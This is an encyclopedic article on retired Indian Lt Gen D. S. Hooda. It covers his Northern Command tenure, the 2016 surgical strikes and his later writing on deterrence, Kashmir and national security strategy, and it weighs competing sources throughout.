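# Lt Gen D. S. Hooda: Army Career and Writing on Indian Security and Military Technology

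## What did Hooda do in the Indian Army before and during his Northern Command tenure?

Deependra Singh Hooda (born 12 November 1956) is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who now writes on national security and military technology. He served from December 1976 to November 2016. For his last two and a half years he headed Northern Command, which faces both Pakistan and China. He held that post in September 2016, when Indian soldiers raided across the Line of Control in what India calls the surgical strikes. He is known in Kashmir for saying publicly that his soldiers had killed civilians by mistake. He is not Deepender Singh Hooda, the Congress member of parliament.

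Northern Command, headquartered at Udhampur in the Jammu region, is responsible for Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh. Its head is the General Officer Commanding-in-Chief (GOC-in-C), whom newspapers usually call the "army commander". Hooda had three corps under him, at Nagrota, Srinagar and Leh. The Line of Control, the military line between Indian-held and Pakistani-held Kashmir, runs to the west. The Line of Actual Control, to the east, separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory. It is disputed and unmarked, so patrols from both armies can cover the same ground, each believing it is on its own side. The Kashmir Valley, where the army has fought an insurgency since 1989, lies between the two lines.

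### From the Gorkha Rifles to XVI Corps

The outline of Hooda's career comes mostly from organisations with an interest in presenting him well, including the think tank where he is a fellow (Delhi Policy Group, *Lt. Gen. Deependra Singh Hooda (Retd.)*) and a speakers' agency (India Speakers Bureau, *Lt Gen D S Hooda*). These two profiles agree on his postings but contain little about how well he did in them.

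Hooda joined the 4th Battalion of the 4th Gorkha Rifles, an infantry regiment, on 15 December 1976. He first served in Nagaland, in north-east India, at the height of the Naga insurgency, and then taught at the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering. After staff college in Canada, he worked on the China desk of the Military Operations Directorate at army headquarters. He then commanded his own battalion, after which the United Nations selected him as the first chief logistics officer of its new mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea. He helped set up camps, engineering and communications support, food supplies and health services across Eritrea.

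By 2005 he was commanding a brigade at Uri, on the Line of Control. When an earthquake devastated the area that year, he led the military's rescue work in that sector. He then returned to Military Operations, this time to work on internal security in Jammu and Kashmir and readiness along the front with Pakistan. As a major general he ran counterinsurgency operations in Manipur and South Assam. He next moved to Strategic Forces Command, which is responsible for India's nuclear forces. There he was in charge of the readiness of the land-based nuclear forces, which Delhi Policy Group calls the "Land Vector".

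Hooda was an infantryman who did technical work at intervals: teaching at the telecommunications college, building a supply and communications system for the UN mission, and keeping nuclear forces ready. Neither biography mentions him developing weapons or running a research programme. The closest he came was later, at Northern Command, where he started a project to give the command an Indian open-source operating system. India Speakers Bureau adds that the army was evaluating the system for wider use, but does not report the result.

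Hooda commanded XVI Corps, at Nagrota in the Jammu region, from 1 September 2012 to April 2014. In *The Current Kashmir Imbroglio* (2018), he called 2012 perhaps the most peaceful year since the insurgency began, with 117 deaths among militants, civilians and security forces, against more than 4,500 in 2001. But ceasefire violations rose from 62 in 2011 to 347 in 2013, security force deaths rose from 17 in 2012 to 61 in 2013, and suicide attacks returned to the Jammu region. He blamed the Pakistani army, which he said was uneasy at Kashmir's growing normality. He became head of Northern Command on 1 June 2014.

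### Floods and a stand-off in the same month

Three months later he faced two emergencies within a few days of each other, at opposite ends of the command. The first was the flood of September 2014. *Natural Disasters amidst Political Crisis* (Venugopal and Yasir, 2015) describes it as the state's most serious natural disaster in sixty years and estimates that it affected some two million people in the Valley. In a critical review of the response, Major General Katoch pointed out that the Central Water Commission issued no flood warnings, although forecasters had predicted heavy rain. He put the army's deployment at about 30,000 personnel. The Hindu reported that the army and the national disaster force had rescued 140,000 people by mid-September.

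Hooda described the flood rescue in an email interview, *Lt Gen who led J&K rescue says, "Past cannot be swept away by floods"* (Ashraf, 2014). He said the Srinagar cantonment, from which the army coordinated the rescue, was under 15 feet of water and had no power or civil communications. He conceded that this delayed work in the city, though "only for a few hours". In the countryside to the south, soldiers could start at once because the army already had small posts there. He denied that the army had saved influential people first, noting that many of the rescuers were Kashmiris themselves, and he gave local volunteers much of the credit. These are a commander's claims about his own operation. He also rejected the political use that others were making of the rescue. When Ashraf asked whether the relief work proved that Kashmir needed the army and its emergency powers, Hooda answered that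 the connection was not tenable and that the flood would not wash away the army's past with Kashmiris.

The other emergency was at Chumar, high in the mountains of south-eastern Ladakh. Indian posts there overlook Chepzi, on the Tibetan side, and the army believed that China wanted to push a road up to the ridge line near an Indian post called 30R, as Deccan Herald reported at the time. The fullest account, StratNews Global's *When Force Was Met With Counter-Force In Ladakh*, is an extract from a 2017 book by the journalist Nitin Gokhale that is openly admiring of the Modi government. According to Gokhale, Chinese patrols began crossing the line by up to three kilometres. Indian troops moved closer to block them and started to build a shelter. Early on 10 September they saw bulldozers approaching, and by sunrise they counted some 300 Chinese soldiers and a construction team starting to build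 a track. The Indians stopped the work, and neither side withdrew.

Hooda's main contribution was his decision earlier that summer to send a brigade of his reserve division to exercise in Ladakh, which let him order it forward to Chumar within days. By 14 September India had about 3,000 soldiers there. President Xi Jinping landed in India on the 17th for his first visit as president, and the same afternoon another 1,000 Chinese troops reached the site. India flew in two more brigades overnight. Gokhale puts the final count at 9,000 Indian troops and about 1,500 Chinese.

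ThePrint's *How India and China resolved three major stand-offs in the Modi era* gives much lower figures, saying the stand-off began on 16 September with 1,500 Indians facing 750 Chinese. Both versions give India the larger force, but they differ more seriously over how the stand-off ended. Gokhale writes only that India stood firm, whereas ThePrint describes a bargain in which China gave up the road from Chepzi to Chumar, and India agreed to demolish an observation hut at Tible and build no bunkers there. Deccan Herald reported similar terms during the talks and noted that officials would not confirm that any surveillance post existed. A Chinese foreign ministry statement, quoted on the blog Thumkar, said both sides completed their withdrawal on 30 September.

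The bargain is the more believable account of how the stand-off ended, since a contemporary report supports it and the two countries had settled a stand-off at Depsang in 2013 in much the same way, with India taking down a shed at Chumar. A bargain does not make the reinforcement pointless. China stopped building the road, and an analyst in IDSA's *Border Standoff* thought that neither side had lost face. But the two countries still disagreed about where the line runs. Carnegie India (2023) included Chumar in a series of stand-offs that the two governments calmed without dealing with their causes.

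Hooda told Gokhale about another, undated incident in which Chinese troops began building a permanent structure in Ladakh. He ordered the corps commander at Leh to send a strong patrol to seize the equipment and knock down whatever had been built, and the patrol did so overnight.

### Budgam and Machil

Hooda's reputation for restraint comes from his time in the Kashmir Valley. On the evening of 3 November 2014, soldiers of 53 Rashtriya Rifles, a unit of the army's counterinsurgency force, fired on a car at Chattergam in Budgam district. They killed Faisal Mohammad, 14, and Mehraj-ud-din Dar, 22, and wounded two others. The army first said the car had driven through two checkpoints and rammed a third. Eyewitnesses and the district magistrate's official report contradicted this, according to The Hindu.

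Four days after the shooting, Hooda told reporters in Srinagar, "We take responsibility for the death of the two boys in Kashmir." The Peninsula's *Army admits 'mistake' in killing teenagers* (2014) described this as a rare admission by the military. Hooda promised a transparent inquiry within ten days, and the army offered a million rupees to each bereaved family. Faisal's father refused, telling The Hindu that his son's blood was not so cheap. The corps commander in Srinagar, Subrata Saha, had already admitted that the soldiers broke the rules of engagement, as The Friday Times noted in a piece that gave both officers little credit for their admissions.

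A reporter also asked about the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act (AFSPA), the emergency law under which soldiers operate in Kashmir. It lets even non-commissioned officers kill on suspicion, and it bars the police from prosecuting a soldier unless the central government agrees. Hooda replied that the act had nothing to do with the case. This was true of the army's own discipline, which AFSPA does not restrict, but not of the police investigation, which could go no further than the Ministry of Defence allowed.

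The inquiry moved quickly, and by 27 November it had indicted nine soldiers. Business Standard's *Nine soldiers indicted for Kashmir killings* quoted an officer who called their conduct a gross violation of the rules of engagement. IBTimes India reported that the file recommending a court martial then went to Hooda for approval. In *When the Indian Army needs a (human) shield*, Panag (2017), himself a former head of Northern Command, praised Hooda's statement as a model of how the army should behave. But he also wrote that the nine were still awaiting action in May 2017, two and a half years after the indictment. Hooda had led Northern Command for two of those years.

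Many in the army already thought Hooda had gone too far. In December 2014 militants killed eight soldiers near Uri, and an angry message circulated among junior officers, blaming the restraints that senior generals had imposed. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made things worse by boasting at an election rally that the army had admitted a mistake for the first time in thirty years. Shukla (2014), in *Confusion in command in Jammu & Kashmir*, found nothing to support the charge about Uri, since no commander asks a sentry on the Line of Control to hold his fire at night. But he thought the junior officers had a legitimate grievance. Their superiors judged them by the number of militants they killed, yet also told them to win over the population. The generals also insisted on keeping AFSPA, a law written for mass insurrection, while asking for restraint. Shukla proposed lifting the act from selected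 areas.

Hooda also had a part in the Machil case, which began in 2010, long before his command, when soldiers lured three villagers to the Line of Control, killed them and passed them off as militants. *Six army men get life sentences in Machil fake encounter case* (Ahmad, 2015) reported that on 7 September 2015 he confirmed life sentences for six army men, two of them officers; most other accounts give five. Human Rights Watch (2014) had welcomed the verdict as rare justice. The description was fair, since in January 2014 the army had closed the Pathribal case, over the killing of five civilians in 2000, for lack of evidence. Newsweek Pakistan quoted Amnesty's India office, which applauded the Machil sentences but wanted civilian authorities to handle all such cases. In July 2017, after Hooda had retired, a military tribunal suspended five of the men's sentences and gave them bail, according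 to The Wire.

### The unrest of 2016

In April 2016, security forces fired on protesters at Handwara in north Kashmir, and the death toll reached four. The Hindu reported that Hooda visited, called the killings "highly regrettable" and again promised a quick inquiry. On 8 July, soldiers and police killed Burhan Wani, a 22-year-old leader of the militant group Hizbul Mujahideen, in a village in south Kashmir. Protests spread from the rural south to the whole Valley within a week. Hooda later wrote that the anger had surprised nobody on the ground, and estimated that about 80 civilians died over four months.

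The police and the Central Reserve Police Force, a federal paramilitary body, faced most of the crowds, and Hooda wanted to keep it that way. On 19 August, with 64 people dead, he told reporters in Srinagar that the army would secure the main roads and reinforce weak police stations, but that there was no case for it to take over. He asked everyone involved to "step back", naming the separatists along with the security forces, governments and student leaders. The Wire's *As Kashmir Curfew continues, Army Commander Asks Separatists to Help Restore Calm* called the appeal unprecedented. But he also asked pointedly where the separatists' protest calendars were coming from, and said that operations against militants in south Kashmir would start again in earnest.

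Hooda also had to answer for the death of Shabir Ahmad Mangoo, a college lecturer. On the night of 17 August, soldiers raided villages around Khrew, near Srinagar, beat residents in their homes and took Mangoo away. He died of his injuries before morning. The Asian Age's *Step back and put heads together* quoted Hooda as saying, "These raids were not sanctioned in the first place." He called the raids unjustified and announced an inquiry. In early 2018 police said they needed official sanction to prosecute the soldiers, and reports put their number at 23. An army official speaking to Scroll.in doubted that anyone had sent the request to the right authority. Mangoo's brother asked the reporter whether anyone had ever been punished. Soldiers carried out similar raids in south Kashmir in the summer of 2017, under Hooda's successor, and senior officers defended those as operational requirements.

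The harshest judgement of these months came from the UN human rights office, OHCHR, in its *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Kashmir* (2018). It concluded that Indian security forces had used excessive force and killed people unlawfully, that shotguns firing metal pellets were among the most dangerous weapons used on protesters, and that AFSPA obstructed justice for victims. India had refused OHCHR staff access, so they relied on public documents and the findings of local groups and could not check allegations directly. India rejected the report, as OHCHR noted in its *Update of the Situation of Human Rights in Indian-Administered Kashmir* (2018–2019). The report covered all the security forces, not Hooda in particular, and forces he did not command were responsible for much of the conduct it condemned. Its criticism of impunity does apply to him, though. He was unusually ready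 to admit that soldiers had done wrong, but as of the last reports no court had punished anyone in either the Budgam or the Khrew case.

Hooda retired on 30 November 2016, two months after the raids across the Line of Control, and Lieutenant General Devraj Anbu succeeded him. He received the Param Vishisht Seva Medal, the Uttam Yudh Seva Medal, the Ati Vishisht Seva Medal, and the Vishisht Seva Medal twice. India gives these medals for distinguished service rather than gallantry.

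## What were the 2016 surgical strikes, and how has Hooda judged them since?

The surgical strikes were raids that Indian special forces made on foot across the Line of Control on the night of 28 September 2016, in retaliation for a militant attack on an army camp at Uri. Indian soldiers had crossed the line before, but this was the first time their government announced it. Hooda has never doubted that the raids were necessary, but he has given different accounts of their purpose and came to regret the publicity.

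### Uri and the decision to retaliate

Four militants broke into the brigade camp at Uri before dawn on 18 September. One battalion was handing over to another, so the camp held more soldiers than usual, and some slept in tents. Lieutenant General Satish Dua, who commanded the corps in Srinagar under Hooda, describes in *When Uri was under attack* how a gas cylinder exploded in the cookhouse and the fire spread to the tents. He counts 18 dead, while several other accounts give 19. In *Exclusive! How the surgical strikes were planned*, Gokhale (2017) quotes Hooda, who had once commanded a brigade at Uri, as admitting that "there were definitely lapses on our part".

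The defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, flew to Srinagar that afternoon and met Dua, Hooda and the army chief, General Dalbir Singh, in Dua's office. According to Dua, Hooda and the army chief spoke first, about the army's readiness and whether a response might escalate. Dua then offered to hit militant camps across the line, provided the government left the targets and timing to the army. Parrikar asked about collateral damage and Indian casualties. Dua replied that his men could avoid inhabited areas, but that he could not guarantee their safety. Parrikar agreed. Prime Minister Modi told his national security adviser, Ajit Doval, that the attack must not go unanswered.

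The army already had plans to draw on. In June 2015 Indian special forces had raided a rebel camp in Myanmar, and commentators on Indian television began asking whether the army could do the same against Pakistan. Hooda told the commanding officers of two special forces battalions to start studying targets across the Line of Control. He recalled asking himself how he could say he was unprepared if he were ordered to go. That winter the two battalions trained for about two months as complete units, after years of working in small teams.

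Millennium Post's *Surgical strike was in planning for 15 months, says Parrikar* (2017) reported Parrikar's later statement that planning began on 9 June 2015. His account makes the operation sound more deliberate than it was. Even Gokhale, who admires the government, writes that neither the generals nor the politicians expected in June 2015 to order such a raid. Hooda describes more modest preparations in The Kashmir Monitor's *'Surgical strike' overhyped, politicised*: "We pulled out our old plans, refurbished them a bit".

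### The raids

The soldiers set out after dark in small groups, through gaps in India's own minefields, according to IDSA's *Uri, Surgical Strikes and International Reactions*. Rain and landslides shift the mines, so even these gaps were dangerous. Dua had banned slide presentations and did not give the operation a name. The teams used the radio only to send a code word when they passed an agreed landmark, while drones filmed their progress. They had to slip past Pakistani posts protected by mines, trip flares and sentries who fired occasional bursts.

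All the teams were supposed to attack at once. Shooting started early at one location, so the commanders had the other teams attack 15 or 20 minutes earlier than planned. At one camp a rocket set off a fuel store, and the smoke blocked the drone's view. The teams then withdrew quickly, as they had rehearsed.

In Onmanorama's *Inside story of surgical strike against Pakistan* (2017), Hooda said there were multiple strikes on both sides of the Pir Panjal, the mountain range between the Kashmir Valley and the Jammu region, and that some soldiers fought at close quarters. Getting them home was the hardest part to plan, and he had aircraft and extra troops in mind in case they had to fight their way out. One soldier lost part of a leg to a landmine on the Indian side. Dua writes that nobody was hurt during the raid, but he may be leaving out this accident or referring only to his own teams.

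### Announcement, denial and disputed facts

On 29 September, after Modi had met his cabinet's security committee, Lieutenant General Ranbir Singh, the director general of military operations (DGMO), announced the strikes. *Statement by Indian Army DGMO Lt Gen Ranbir Singh* (2016), published on narendramodi.in, justified the raids as pre-emptive. Singh said militants had gathered at "launch pads" near the Line of Control and were about to cross and attack Indian cities. He claimed "significant casualties" among them and "those providing support to them", and said that India planned no further operations and that he had informed his Pakistani counterpart.

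Pakistan's army said there had only been firing across the Line of Control. In a statement carried by Aaj English TV, it called the strikes an illusion created by Indian intelligence. It also took more than 40 journalists to two of the reported strike sites. Hooda thought the denial was useful to India because he expected it to keep any Pakistani response very limited.

There is now little doubt that Indian soldiers crossed the Line of Control. Khan, in *India's 'surgical strikes' in Kashmir*, a BBC investigation on the Pakistani side, found that they went more than a kilometre in places and attacked Pakistani border posts. Pakistani police privately admitted that there had been a ground assault in the Poonch sector. Pakistani officials acknowledged that two soldiers were killed, and their defence minister said nine were injured. Some early Indian claims were wrong. Unnamed sources in DNA's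 *Full text of Indian Army's statement about surgical strike* (2016) said troops arrived by helicopter, but a government minister said the next day that the operation took place on the ground, and Dua describes his commandos walking in. "Surgical strike" normally suggests a precise attack from the air, and *'Surgical Strikes' Mark Change in India's Stance on Cross-Border Attacks* uses "a commando raid" instead.

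The number of militants killed is much less certain. The Northlines gave an early figure in its headline, *7 Terror Camps destroyed, 38 terrorists killed*, and NDTV later reported an army estimate of 30 to 70, including the militants' handlers. Indian sources told The Tribune that intercepted Pakistani radio messages indicated at least ten deaths at one group of launch pads. In The Quint's *Eyewitnesses at LoC confirm surgical strikes with graphic details*, witnesses across the line described trucks carrying bodies away for secret burial. Khan, however, found little evidence that the Indians had hit any militants, though villagers at Dudhnial had seen one or two damaged structures near a Pakistani post. When members of parliament asked for a number, the government's written answer, Lok Sabha's *Surgical Strikes* (2016), only repeated the phrase "significant casualties". Some militants probably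 died, but the higher figures are Indian estimates that outsiders cannot check.

Indian politicians also argued over whether the raids were the first of their kind. In October 2016 the foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that the army had carried out limited operations across the line before. Rediff's *Cross-LoC strikes happened in past too* (2016) noted that this seemed to contradict Parrikar. Dalbir Singh told The Hans India (2018) that the earlier actions were local and had no political approval. Vinod Bhatia, a former DGMO, was more dismissive in The News Minute's *We never carried out surgical strikes during UPA rule*, saying that soldiers might cross by a few metres in a firefight.

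By the May 2019 election, the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was saying that there was no record of earlier surgical strikes, while the opposition Congress party listed six. Hooda, who had by then advised Congress on security, told reporters that the army had certainly crossed the Line of Control before, though he did not know the dates or places. Business Standard's *Surgical strikes took place before Modi government too, says Lt Gen Hooda* also quoted him as saying that no party should bring the army into elections. He had already told NDTV that the 2016 operation differed because it was larger and the government chose to acknowledge it. This is close to Dalbir Singh's position. The parties were mostly arguing about which operations counted as surgical strikes.

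### Hooda's part in the operation

London Speaker Bureau's *Deependra Singh Hooda* says that Hooda "planned and conducted" the strikes. The Delhi Policy Group biography says only that he was army commander when they were launched. The author's note in Dua's *India's Bravehearts* (2020) says that Dua "planned and executed the surgical strikes in Kashmir".

These claims overlap because the operation had several levels. The government approved it, and the Military Operations Directorate, which Ranbir Singh headed in September 2016, had discussed possible targets with Hooda's staff. Hooda had ordered the preparations in 2015. He approved the plans after Uri and watched the raids on a live video feed, according to NDTV. Dua ran the operation in Kashmir and reported to Hooda when his men were back. Dua's area did not extend south of the Pir Panjal, so Hooda was the field commander responsible for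 both halves of the operation.

The phrase "planned and conducted" therefore gives Hooda some credit that belongs to Dua and the two battalion commanders. The think tank's wording understates Hooda's role because it omits the 2015 order. Dua says the idea of a bold riposte came to him in a helicopter on the day of the Uri attack, but by then Hooda's battalions had been studying targets for more than a year.

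### "Even success has its burden"

In 2017 Hooda said the strikes were meant to send "a strong message" that artillery or aircraft could not have conveyed. Pakistani officials had warned after the Myanmar raid that their country was not Myanmar. They went quiet after the September 2016 strikes, and he called this "more of a moral victory". He told NDTV that Indians listening to Pakistani radios had heard panic and that Pakistan had cancelled leave. But he admitted that infiltration had not fallen after the strikes and seemed to have risen slightly.

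He was more critical on 7 December 2018, while moderating a panel at the Military Literature Festival in Chandigarh. By then the BJP had used the raids in its election campaigning. "Did the overhype help? I say, completely no," he said, and added that it was not good when military operations became political. He worried about the next operation too: "if you hype a successful operation, then even success has its burden". Commanders might become cautious for fear of casualties or of a less impressive result. (Tehelka's *Military Literature Festival highlights unnecessary hype over surgical strike* gives the phrase about success to another panellist, Ajai Shukla.)

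His remarks on secrecy are hard to reconcile. He said that there had been "no option" but to publicise the strikes, because the media and the army's own soldiers were asking what the army was doing about so many deaths. But when an audience member asked, he said that in hindsight secrecy would have been better. He most likely accepted the announcement as unavoidable at the time and objected mainly to the two years of celebration that followed. The Wire's *Constant hype around surgical strikes unwarranted, cautions ex Lt General Hooda* (2018) supports this, since it reports that he called the initial euphoria natural.

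Other panellists said the raids had no strategic value because they would not stop Pakistan from backing attacks. Hooda replied that Northern Command had never expected them to. Official statements described the raids as pre-emptive, but Hooda said people were free to call them revenge and that, to the officers planning them, "this had to be done".

The army chief, General Bipin Rawat, called the remarks an individual's perceptions but said he respected Hooda's words very much. Rahul Gandhi, the Congress president, used Hooda's complaint about politicisation against Modi. He praised Hooda as a true soldier and accused Modi of using the military as a personal asset, as Scroll.in's *Surgical strikes were 'overhyped', says former Army officer who oversaw operations* reported. Ranbir Singh, who by then held Hooda's old command, replied that the strikes had succeeded and had conveyed a message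 to Pakistan. Observer Research Foundation's *The politics of surgical strikes* disagreed, pointing out that militants attacked the corps headquarters at Nagrota two months after the raids and the Sunjuwan camp in early 2018. India did not respond to either attack with a comparable strike.

### Balakot and two claims of victory

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police near Pulwama in Kashmir, and the Pakistan-based group Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack. On 26 February India bombed what it said was one of the group's camps at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistani aircraft struck back the next day, and India lost a fighter jet. Pakistan captured the pilot and then returned him.

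Accounts still differ on what the Balakot bombing achieved. The Caravan's *The Balakot Misdirection* calls it a military failure in which India missed its targets and shot down one of its own helicopters. Joshi (2024), in *Five Years of Balakot*, argues that it harmed Pakistan's army and raised doubts about when Pakistan would use nuclear weapons.

Hooda discussed the disagreement in an essay for the Stimson Center, *Three Years After Balakot*. He wrote that India had concluded it could use limited force without nuclear escalation, while Pakistan had concluded it could respond in kind and go further. He quoted Khalid Kidwai, a retired Pakistani general, who said that nuclear weapons had deterred India from going beyond "a single unsuccessful airstrike". With neither side backing down, Hooda expected both to use force step by step in the next crisis, as they did in 2025. He thought fears of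 a nuclear exchange were overblown and worried more that public opinion could push leaders into crowd-pleasing decisions.

He also wrote that the best possible solution would be for both sides to be able to claim victory, but four years later he treated that outcome as a problem.

### The argument of July 2026

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan-based militants. India responded on the night of 6 May with Operation Sindoor, hitting nine sites. Pakistan retaliated, India extended its strikes to Pakistani military facilities, and the two countries agreed to stop fighting on 10 May.

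Hooda (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and India's Deterrence Challenge*, uses this crisis to ask whether India's strikes discourage further attacks. He starts from the claim that since 2016 India has moved from restraint to deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging attacks by making the attacker expect severe retaliation. This gives the 2016 raids a larger purpose than he described in 2018. Both accounts can be true, since a government may want to deter attacks while its generals want to hit back, but he does not explain the change.

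Deterrence, he continues, needs three things. A country must be able to hurt its adversary (capability), the adversary must believe that it will (credibility), and the adversary must receive the threat and understand it as intended (communication). Destroying a target therefore does not deter by itself, because deterrence depends on the lesson the adversary draws from the strike, and the adversary may draw the wrong one.

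Hooda defines cognitive warfare as the deliberate and continuous manipulation of how people perceive and interpret events, for strategic advantage. It targets the conclusions people draw, so it can weaken deterrence by making a strong force look ineffective or a firm government look divided, without destroying any aircraft.

He finds three such contests in Operation Sindoor:

- **Capability.** Pakistan stressed India's aircraft losses, while India stressed that it had kept striking regardless.
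- **Resolve and control of escalation.** India said it had widened its strikes on its own terms. Pakistan said its retaliation had set limits on them.
- **The ending.** India said it stopped because it had met its objectives. Pakistan said its retaliation had forced India to stop, and other accounts credited American diplomacy. India's foreign secretary insisted to a parliamentary panel that the decision was bilateral, according to The Week's *There was no nuclear signalling by Pakistan, Misri tells parliamentary panel* (2025).

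Each government could therefore take the same four days as proof that its strategy worked. Hooda calls this "deterrence ambiguity" and warns that Pakistan may enter the next crisis too sure of its ability to contain India.

Hooda says planners should decide before a crisis what they want Pakistan's generals to conclude, and choose targets to suit. He wants Pakistan to be certain that India will retaliate after a major attack, but unsure how far it will go. Between crises, he thinks India should add diplomatic, financial and legal pressure and share evidence about militant networks with other governments.

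During a crisis, a standing interagency body should verify the claims that matter and ignore the rest. Officials should say what they have confirmed, what is provisional and what they cannot disclose. They should also use the hotline between the two DGMOs to reach Pakistan's army without going through the media. Carnegie India noted that India had already released video and satellite images on the first morning of the 2025 crisis because people had questioned its proof in earlier ones.

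### How well does the argument hold up?

The Pulwama attack followed the 2016 raids, and the Pahalgam attack followed both the raids and the Balakot strike. If the aim was to prevent major attacks, punitive strikes had failed at least twice before Operation Sindoor. They may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without them. But these failures put the burden of proof on those who say the strikes work, including Modi, who told parliament that the planners of attacks now lose sleep (Prime Minister's Office's *PM addresses the Lok Sabha during a special discussion on Operation Sindoor*).

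Hooda's explanation is that the signal gets distorted on the way. But, as he half concedes, Pakistan's army has its own damage reports, so propaganda is unlikely to mislead it about what India hit. His better point is that the army, having told the public that it won and seen its chief promoted to field marshal, cannot easily act on what it privately knows. If that is right, faster verification and a hotline will help only a little. Ranbir Singh told his Pakistani counterpart about the 2016 raids directly, and infiltration still did not fall. Hooda adds that confrontation with India brings Pakistan's army money and political authority, and that its behaviour will change only if India threatens those interests directly. A short, limited strike may serve those interests instead.

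India faces the same risk. In 2018 Hooda saw that celebration could limit Indian commanders' options, but in 2026 he writes mainly about Pakistan's narrative of victory. He does warn India against exaggerated claims, and the Delhi Policy Group summary of his brief says that both countries could enter the next crisis with more confidence. *Post Operation Sindoor Jingoism to Reality Check* (2025), from the Indian army think tank CLAWS, warns more bluntly of a "halo" around the 2016 strikes, a belief that Indian forces can enter enemy territory, win and come home unharmed. Hooda asks officials to be open about what they have confirmed, but he never says how many aircraft India lost in 2025.

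Pakistani writers do interpret these crises much as Hooda says. Qadir (2016), in *India's delusions*, rejected India's account of the first strikes, and a Daily Times commentator called the 2019 air battle an Indian defeat. But published commentary is part of the contest Hooda describes, so it is poor evidence of what Pakistan's generals believe. He recognises this and tells analysts to study conduct instead, including doctrine, training, deployments and support for militant groups.

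Pakistan's conduct is also hard to interpret. Dua noted with satisfaction that after 2016 Pakistan had to post soldiers to guard against another raid, but Hooda said that infiltration went up slightly in the same period. Pakistan's army had evidently learned to expect Indian raids and prepared for them, but it did not stop the infiltrators. A long quiet spell would be no easier to interpret, because it could come from fear of India or from trouble elsewhere. Hooda lists the questions to ask but does not say what answers, over how many years, would show that Pakistan had been deterred.

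## What public roles has Hooda taken since he retired?

On 21 February 2019, Hooda agreed to lead a national security task force for the opposition Congress party, less than three months after he complained that politicians had overhyped the surgical strikes. Since then he has worked mostly for think tanks and as a columnist. He also sits on two cyber security advisory boards.

### The Congress task force

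Congress asked Hooda to write a vision paper for the country a week after the Pulwama bombing and weeks before a general election, while it was attacking the government over security lapses. According to a party statement in The Hindu, he would consult "a select group of experts". He told ThePrint that he had not joined the party, and Rahul Gandhi let him choose the other members. Devadas (2019), in *Borrowing a BJP Move*, thought the job made him a candidate for national security adviser if Congress won. Hooda denied that this was the plan and said his task was to draw up a five-year road map for foreign and security policy.

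He gave Gandhi the document on 31 March, as The Quint's *Lt Gen Hooda Submits National Security Vision Doc to Rahul Gandhi* (2019) reported. Congress released it for public comment on 21 April, during the election, and Hooda appeared at the press conference with two former ministers, P. Chidambaram and Jairam Ramesh. In the preface, he thanked the practitioners who had helped him, without naming them, and took responsibility for the final text.

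### What the strategy proposed

Hooda (2019), in *India's National Security Strategy*, used a broad definition of security that took in jobs, water and inequality as well as armies. The main proposals in its five chapters were:

- Global affairs: a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council, and relations with China based on reciprocity.
- The neighbourhood: steady diplomatic and economic pressure on Pakistan, limited military action against militant groups when necessary, and talks if Pakistan showed results. Border negotiators should concentrate on agreeing with China where the Line of Actual Control runs.
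- Internal conflicts: a clear political aim in Kashmir, with the number of militants killed no longer the main measure of success.
- Protecting people: action on climate, pollution and unemployment, and new skills for workers whose jobs automation threatens.
- Capabilities: a single military adviser to the government, defence budgets tied to an approved plan, a parliamentary committee to oversee intelligence, and army command of the police force that guards the Chinese border.

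Hooda was more specific about cyber security. He argued that India tended to see cyber attacks as a technical problem when they were a form of warfare. He said the government should announce that it would treat a malicious attack as a hostile act and might respond by military, diplomatic or economic means as well as in cyberspace. He wanted the armed forces to lead the response instead of the intelligence agencies, and a planned Defence Cyber Agency to become a full Cyber Command. He admitted that the main difficulty was that a country often cannot tell who attacked it. Threats to retaliate are much less effective when the attacker is unknown.

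He also wanted critical networks to move gradually to Indian operating systems, microelectronics and encryption, an idea close to the open-source system he had started at Northern Command. He supported data localisation, which requires companies to store Indians' data in India, because Indian law applies only there. But he wrote in the same chapter that data already in India was unsafe, since most of the companies that owned it were American and outside Indian legal control. So by his own account, storing data in India would not be enough to protect it, and India still had no privacy law.

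Artificial intelligence appears mainly as a threat to service jobs and as one of several fields where India lagged. Hooda wanted the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the government's weapons research body, to focus on such fields and pass simpler work to industry.

He did not estimate the cost of any of this or say what India should give up if it could not afford everything. A commentator writing for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) called the document "not exceptional" and pointed out that few people would argue with its five aims. The commentator still welcomed it because a party had put its thinking on security in writing, and urged the BJP to do the same.

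Chidambaram said that Congress had taken several features of the plan, according to Gulf News' *India election*, and Greater Kashmir reported his promise that a Congress government would try to carry out the plan's five points. Congress lost the election, and in the *National Security* chapter of its 2024 manifesto it was still complaining that India had no formal strategy. A contributor to The Wire proposed a more modest substitute, a government white paper.

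### Think tanks, advisory boards and talks

Hooda's most regular work is at the Delhi Policy Group, where he was a Senior Fellow and is now Distinguished Fellow for Military Strategy. He contributes to its *India Strategic Review*, a monthly assessment of events and policies in India's immediate and continental neighbourhood. The group also publishes his longer briefs. Two from spring 2026 covered Pakistan's mediation in the US-Iran war and the Indian military's plans for 2047.

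He co-founded a second New Delhi think tank, the Council for Strategic and Defense Research. He also holds non-executive advisory roles at the CyberPeace Foundation, a charity that works on cyber protection and training, and at the Cyber Security Research Centre of Punjab Engineering College in Chandigarh.

He also lectures. In June 2019 he spoke to public policy students at IIM Bangalore, a business school, about threats to national security. He told them that peace with Pakistan was crucial for the border states, but that policy had to combine a strong military response with work at the international level.

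### Kashmir

In his 2018 article *The Current Kashmir Imbroglio*, Hooda blamed Pakistan's army for reviving the violence but gave as much attention to causes inside Kashmir. The 2014 state election produced no majority, and the BJP formed a government with the Peoples Democratic Party. This shocked many people in the Valley, where local parties had campaigned to keep the BJP out. About 70 per cent of people in the Valley were under 35 and had known conflict for most of their lives. Male unemployment was 41 per cent. As more local men became militants, villagers began crowding around army operations to help them escape, because the militants were the sons and brothers of local families.

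Hooda objected to officials who dismissed stone-throwers as paid agents. He thought a permanent settlement was not yet possible and that the government should first calm the street unrest. He also thought it should help young people injured by pellet guns, create jobs inside the state, and stop jailing arrested teenagers with hardened militants. In his view, militants who surrendered needed a safe life afterwards more than money.

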